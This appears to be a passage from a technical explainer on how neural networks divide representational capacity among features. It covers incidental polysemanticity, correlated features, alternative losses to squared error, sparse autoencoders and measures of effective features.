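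Masip and colleagues use capacity to describe how features change during training. They don't calculate the shares that would minimise the loss for all the tasks together, so their study doesn't test whether networks divide capacity optimally either.

### Language models

None of these studies measured capacity in a trained language model. The Vision Transformer is the closest case because language models are also transformers, but its task and size are very different.

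The main obstacle is that C_i depends on the list of features. In a toy model, the researcher chooses the inputs and knows the list. In a language model, researchers have to estimate it with a tool such as a crosscoder, and errors in the estimate can change the measured capacities even though the model stays the same. If the tool lists the same feature twice with identical vectors, neither copy can have a capacity above 1/2. If it misses features, the ones it finds appear to have more capacity than they really do.

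A total close to the budget would be weak evidence that a network divides its dimensions this way, because random vectors come close too. A better test would be to predict how capacity should vary across features and then check each feature's share. The prediction would require estimates of how sparse each feature is and how much giving it extra capacity would reduce the loss, both made without using the measured capacities.

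## What happens when the assumptions do not hold?

The capacity budget follows from the weights alone, so it holds for any data and any loss. The best division of that budget depends on further assumptions. The quadratic model's solution assumes that the features are independent and that the network computes a sum of squares. Training may not reach this optimum, and we can calculate it only if we know the features.

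### Sharing without scarcity

If a layer has at least as many dimensions as features and extra capacity is always useful, the capacity account predicts that each feature gets a full dimension. Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, found polysemantic neurons in networks with enough neurons for every feature. They call this incidental polysemanticity because it comes from random starting weights and the course of training rather than a shortage of neurons.

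The group's preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism in a ReLU autoencoder without biases. The network has N features and D ≥ N hidden neurons, and only one feature is active in each input. The training loss includes an L1 penalty, a constant γ times the sum of the absolute values in the hidden layer. This penalty favours representing each feature with few neurons.

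While an embedding vector is shorter than 1, the reconstruction error makes each of its weights grow in proportion to the weight's size. The penalty shrinks all nonzero weights at the same rate. Up to a constant factor, a weight grows only if its absolute value is above

γ/(1 − n_i),

where n_i is the squared length of the vector. This threshold rises as the vector approaches its full length. With γ = 0.01, it is 0.1 when n_i is 0.9 and 0.5 when n_i is 0.98. In the end only one weight survives, usually the one that was largest at the start.

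Sometimes two features start with their largest weights on the same neuron. If these weights have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one of them loses the neuron. If the signs differ, the features form an opposite pair, and the ReLU removes the negative interference, so both can stay on the neuron. Two features start on the same neuron with probability 1/D, and in half of these cases the signs differ. There are about N²/2 pairs of features, so we expect about N²/(4D) polysemantic neurons.

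The group tested this with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The counts roughly followed the formula, which gives 64 polysemantic neurons for the narrowest network and 4 for the widest. Adding neurons therefore reduces the count slowly, and the formula doesn't fall below one polysemantic neuron until the network has more than 16,384 neurons.

A theory of optimal capacities can't rule out the opposite pairs, because they are optimal too. When only one feature is active at a time, a pair reconstructs both of its features as well as two separate neurons would. Each feature in the pair has a capacity of 1/2, and raising it to 1 wouldn't lower the loss. The optimality conditions hold with μ = 0, and they allow many divisions. The starting weights determine which one training reaches.

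One reader objected that the result probably depends on features never being active together, and predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if they sometimes were. The group agreed that this needed testing, but replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. Two features that already share a neuron can also continue to share it despite some co-occurrence. Giving one of them a small weight ε on an unused neuron lowers the reconstruction error by an amount proportional to ε², but raises the L1 penalty by an amount proportional to ε. For small ε the increase in the penalty is larger, so gradient descent leaves the features together even if separate neurons would give a lower loss. We can't infer from this how many pairs would form if features occurred together from the start of training.

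The L1 penalty is unusual in practice, but Lecomte et al. report that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity. This is plausible because *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* found that training with noise implicitly adds terms to the loss that make neurons fire sparsely.

This kind of sharing depends on the path of training, so it may be possible to undo it without redesigning the network. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests copying a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to each copy's incoming weights and training for a few more steps. Each copy might then come to represent one of the features. The paper doesn't test this or determine how much of the polysemanticity in real networks is incidental.

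### Correlated features

The derivation of the quadratic model's loss drops every product in which a feature appears exactly once, such as x_1³x_2, because independence makes its average zero. It also sets the average of x_1²x_2² to 1. Both steps fail when features are correlated. The expected loss then contains terms proportional to the dot products between embedding vectors, not only to their squares, so it depends on whether two vectors point in similar or opposite directions.

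Two Gaussian features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 show how large the effect can be. The average of x_1³x_2 is 1.5 instead of 0, and the average of x_1²x_2² is 1.5 instead of 1. The table lists the loss with the best bias when the target is x_1² + x_2² and there is one neuron.

| What the neuron stores | Capacities | Loss if independent | Loss if correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
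| x_1 only, at its best length | 1 and 0 | 2 | 1.875 |
| 0.71x_1 + 0.71x_2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.71x_1 − 0.71x_2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2 | 4.5 |

The last two rows have the same capacities and lengths, but one loss is nine times the other, so the loss no longer depends only on capacities and lengths. The kurtosis threshold also fails. These features have a kurtosis of exactly 3, at which independent features would gain nothing from sharing, yet sharing reduces the loss by almost three quarters. This reduction is large enough that features with a kurtosis slightly below 3 would also share.

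Features in real text are often correlated. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU autoencoders on passages from Wikipedia. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, so the features were known but had realistic correlations. For example, "December" often occurs near "Christmas", and the network learned overlapping embedding vectors for the two words. When both appeared, "December" strengthened the output for "Christmas", an effect Prieto and colleagues call constructive interference.

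Words related to the Beatles provide a clearer test. The network reconstructed each of these words very poorly when it was the only input. In real passages, its reconstructions explained more than half of the variance in "Beatles" and in the band members' surnames. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved the reconstruction, so interference was not only harmful.

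The vectors for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. No two of these vectors were orthogonal, so each month had a capacity below 1. A linear decoder still explained 98% of their variance, which shows that correlations can make features much easier to decode.

These arrangements are more likely when dimensions are scarce. In a smaller experiment with twelve features whose correlations formed a cycle, the ReLU autoencoder arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions it placed them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension. In the network trained on text, words clustered by meaning with 200 dimensions, and less strongly with 800.

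Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared weights, brought the clusters back. Prieto and colleagues explain this by comparing the total squared length of the embedding vectors. A network that relies on the ReLU to remove interference needs a vector of length close to 1 for each feature it represents, so the total is about N. The total is only D if the network instead relies on correlations, because it can project the inputs onto the D directions in which they vary most.

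Weight decay can even make extra capacity harmful. In the extreme case, two features always have the same value x, so the target x_1² + x_2² is 2x². With two neurons, two orthogonal vectors of length 1 compute it exactly, and so do two identical vectors of length 0.71. The squared lengths add up to 2 for the orthogonal vectors and 1 for the identical ones, so weight decay penalises the identical vectors less, although they give each feature a capacity of only 1/2 instead of 1. This violates the assumption that more capacity never raises the loss.

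Choosing different features can sometimes restore independence. In the Gaussian example, the sum and difference of x_1 and x_2 are independent, with variances 1.5 and 0.5 after scaling, so a version of the model that allowed unequal variances would apply to them. But removing correlations doesn't generally make non-Gaussian features independent, and people may not be able to interpret the new features.

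The two reasons for overlap can coexist. In one network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues classified the 522 most frequent words as readable by a linear decoder and another 4,073 as needing a non-linear one. They have no complete theory of when each one dominates, and their networks are much simpler than language models.

Some geometric patterns don't come from sharing capacity. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using 1,000 cities. The data contained no correlations between cities, but the embeddings still formed a map because the network had learned each city's two coordinates. The full network was 98% accurate. Its accuracy was 93% with only the directions that encode the coordinates, and 22% without them. Treating each city as a feature that competes for capacity would miss these coordinates.

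### Other losses and decoders

Even with independent features, the ReLU autoencoder's loss isn't a sum of terms that each contain one capacity. Reversing one arrow in the triangle doesn't change the capacities, the lengths, or the quadratic model's loss. But in the ReLU autoencoder without a bias, it raises the squared error for a single active feature of value 1 from 0 to an average of 1/3, because the reversed arrow has positive dot products with the other two.

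The ReLU also acts on the total interference from all active features. Positive interference from one feature can cancel negative interference from another, so we can't add up the errors pair by pair. We can still define L as the lowest loss for each division of capacity, but L may not separate into one term per feature.

The kurtosis threshold of 3 depends on the same details. It comes from comparing the variance of x_i² with that of x_ix_j, and neither product appears in the autoencoder's target. Suppose two equally important features each equal 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, which gives them a kurtosis of about 1.8. An autoencoder with one dimension has a mean squared error of 0.21 if it stores the first feature and outputs the average value of the second, but 0.18 if it stores them as an opposite pair. The autoencoder therefore shares the dimension, whereas the quadratic model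 wouldn't at this kurtosis.

*The Persian Rug* (2024) shows that the autoencoder's loss becomes mathematically tractable when there are very many features and they are all statistically alike. The loss then depends on the individual weights only through their large-scale statistics. Because all features are equally important in this setting, the result can't be used to determine how much capacity a more important feature should get.

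### Does squared error prevent superposition?

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Linda and Phil argue that squared error gives a network no incentive to use superposition. The quadratic model looks like a counterexample, because it uses squared error and still shares dimensions among features.

The post came from a failed experiment. Linda had trained a network to perform more small computations than it had hidden neurons, and added noise to the inputs. She expected a compromise between spreading each computation over many neurons, which would help the network distinguish the computations, and using few neurons, which would let less noise through. Instead, the network used as few neurons as it could.

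To find out why, Linda and Phil studied a linear autoencoder in which every feature is 0 or 1 and exactly z features are active at a time. When z = 1, a network with N features and D dimensions can represent D features and ignore the rest. Its squared error is then 1 when an ignored feature is active and 0 otherwise, so its average squared error is (N − D)/N. For three features in two dimensions, this is 1/3.

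If the three features form a triangle instead, and the decoder multiplies the readings by a, the error is

(1 − a)² + 2(a/2)².

The best choice is a = 2/3, which again gives 1/3. Linda and Phil found the same tie for a tetrahedron in three dimensions. They suspected that with one active feature, every embedding that uses all the dimensions has the same loss, but they had no proof they trusted.

With one active feature, the average of x_ix_j is 0 when i ≠ j and 1/N when i = j. The best linear readout therefore has an average squared error of (N − D)/N for every W with rank D, by the earlier low-rank argument.

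The tie depends on the linear decoder, which makes squared error depend only on averages of products of two feature values. These averages are the same for sparse and dense features once we rescale the features. The quadratic model squares its neurons before computing the error, so its loss involves products of four feature values and depends on kurtosis. This breaks the tie in favour of sharing when k is above 3. A ReLU in the decoder can also break the tie, as in the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues. The post's opening claim about "any type of toy model of superposition" is therefore too broad.

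Linda and Phil also define superposition more narrowly, excluding features with identical embedding vectors even though such features share a dimension and each have a capacity below 1. This changes which arrangements are called superposition but not the result of the comparison, because identical vectors also tie with the other arrangements.

Their advice to replace squared error with another loss still makes sense for linear decoders. The fourth power of the error, for example, penalises one large error much more than several small ones. For three features in two dimensions, ignoring one feature still gives a loss of 1/3, but arranging all three in a triangle gives only 0.037. In their experiments with one active feature, squared error was the only one of four losses that produced no clear pattern in the embeddings. *A tale of three theories* describes another toy model whose loss was changed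 because squared error was degenerate.

### Unknown features

After publication, Scherlis's group told readers that they could apply the analysis one layer at a time to networks trained on real data, and that anyone who knew a layer's features could calculate the marginal value of capacity for each. The group saw identifying the features as the main challenge.

One reader suggested using marginal values to find features instead of listing them all. One could search for the combination of input pixels with the most extreme marginal value, adjust the network for that feature, and repeat. The group encouraged someone to try this, but worried that the search would find a mixture of features instead of a real one. The marginal value isn't a linear function of the embedding vector, so a mixture can have a higher marginal value than any of its parts.

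In the quadratic model, it is also hard to tell whether the formula for marginal value applies without knowing the true features. For a feature that shares dimensions, the formula gives 2n_i²/C_i², where n_i is the squared length of the feature's vector and C_i is its capacity. Suppose we rotate the input axes to replace the sharing features with mixtures of them. Because the sharing features form a tight frame, squared length divided by capacity equals λ for every mixture with a nonzero vector. The formula therefore gives 2λ² for these mixtures, the same as for the true features, even though it isn't valid for mixtures, which usually aren't independent.

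The usual tool for estimating features is a sparse autoencoder, which learns a long list of directions and describes each state of a layer as a combination of a few of them. Shi and colleagues caution that a sparse autoencoder can score well while splitting one feature into several. In one study they review, sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting positions scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

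### Changing the returns to capacity

Another reader asked whether networks could be made easier to interpret by changing the loss so that returns no longer diminish. Scherlis's group agreed that a loss with increasing returns should reduce polysemanticity, but they didn't know what to add to the loss because they had no general way to define capacity across architectures and losses. They also thought that reducing polysemanticity might make a network perform worse.

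In the quadratic model, where the capacities are known, we can calculate how much penalizing fractional capacities increases the error. For two features of importance 1 that divide one dimension, with k = 9, we add a penalty of cC_i(1 − C_i) per feature. The penalty is zero at capacities of 0 and 1 and largest at 1/2. Returns increase over the whole range only if c is above 96, but c = 15 is enough to make giving the whole dimension to one feature optimal. Each neuron then represents one feature, but the error on the original task rises from 3.2 to 8. Using the same penalty in a language model would require a reliable list of its features.

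### Counting effective features

Some measures avoid the need for true features by working with estimates. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and add up how strongly each estimated feature is active across many inputs. Dividing by the total gives each feature a share p_i. They then calculate the entropy H, which is −Σp_i log p_i with the natural logarithm, and define the number of effective features as

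F = e^H.

If four features have equal shares, F is 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition, ψ. For a layer with two neurons, ψ is 2 in the first case and about 1.3 in the second.

These shares can't be substituted for capacities, because a feature's p_i depends on how often and how strongly it is active, while C_i depends only on the embedding vectors. The p_i always add up to 1, but the C_i can add up to as much as D. F can exceed the number of neurons, which total capacity never does. A high ψ doesn't show which features share dimensions or how unequally they share them.

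Four features need four dimensions to have orthogonal embedding vectors, even when their shares are unequal and F is only 2.6. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could encode the features without interference, which is too strong if "without interference" means that the embedding vectors are orthogonal.

The measure tracks superposition in toy models, where its correlation with the known answer was 0.94. Bereska and colleagues also applied it to Pythia-70M, a small language model, where the number of effective features peaked in the early layers. They also found that dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, reduced the number of effective features. Adversarial training, which exposes a network to inputs designed to fool it, raised the number when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, and lowered it when the task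 was hard or the network was small.
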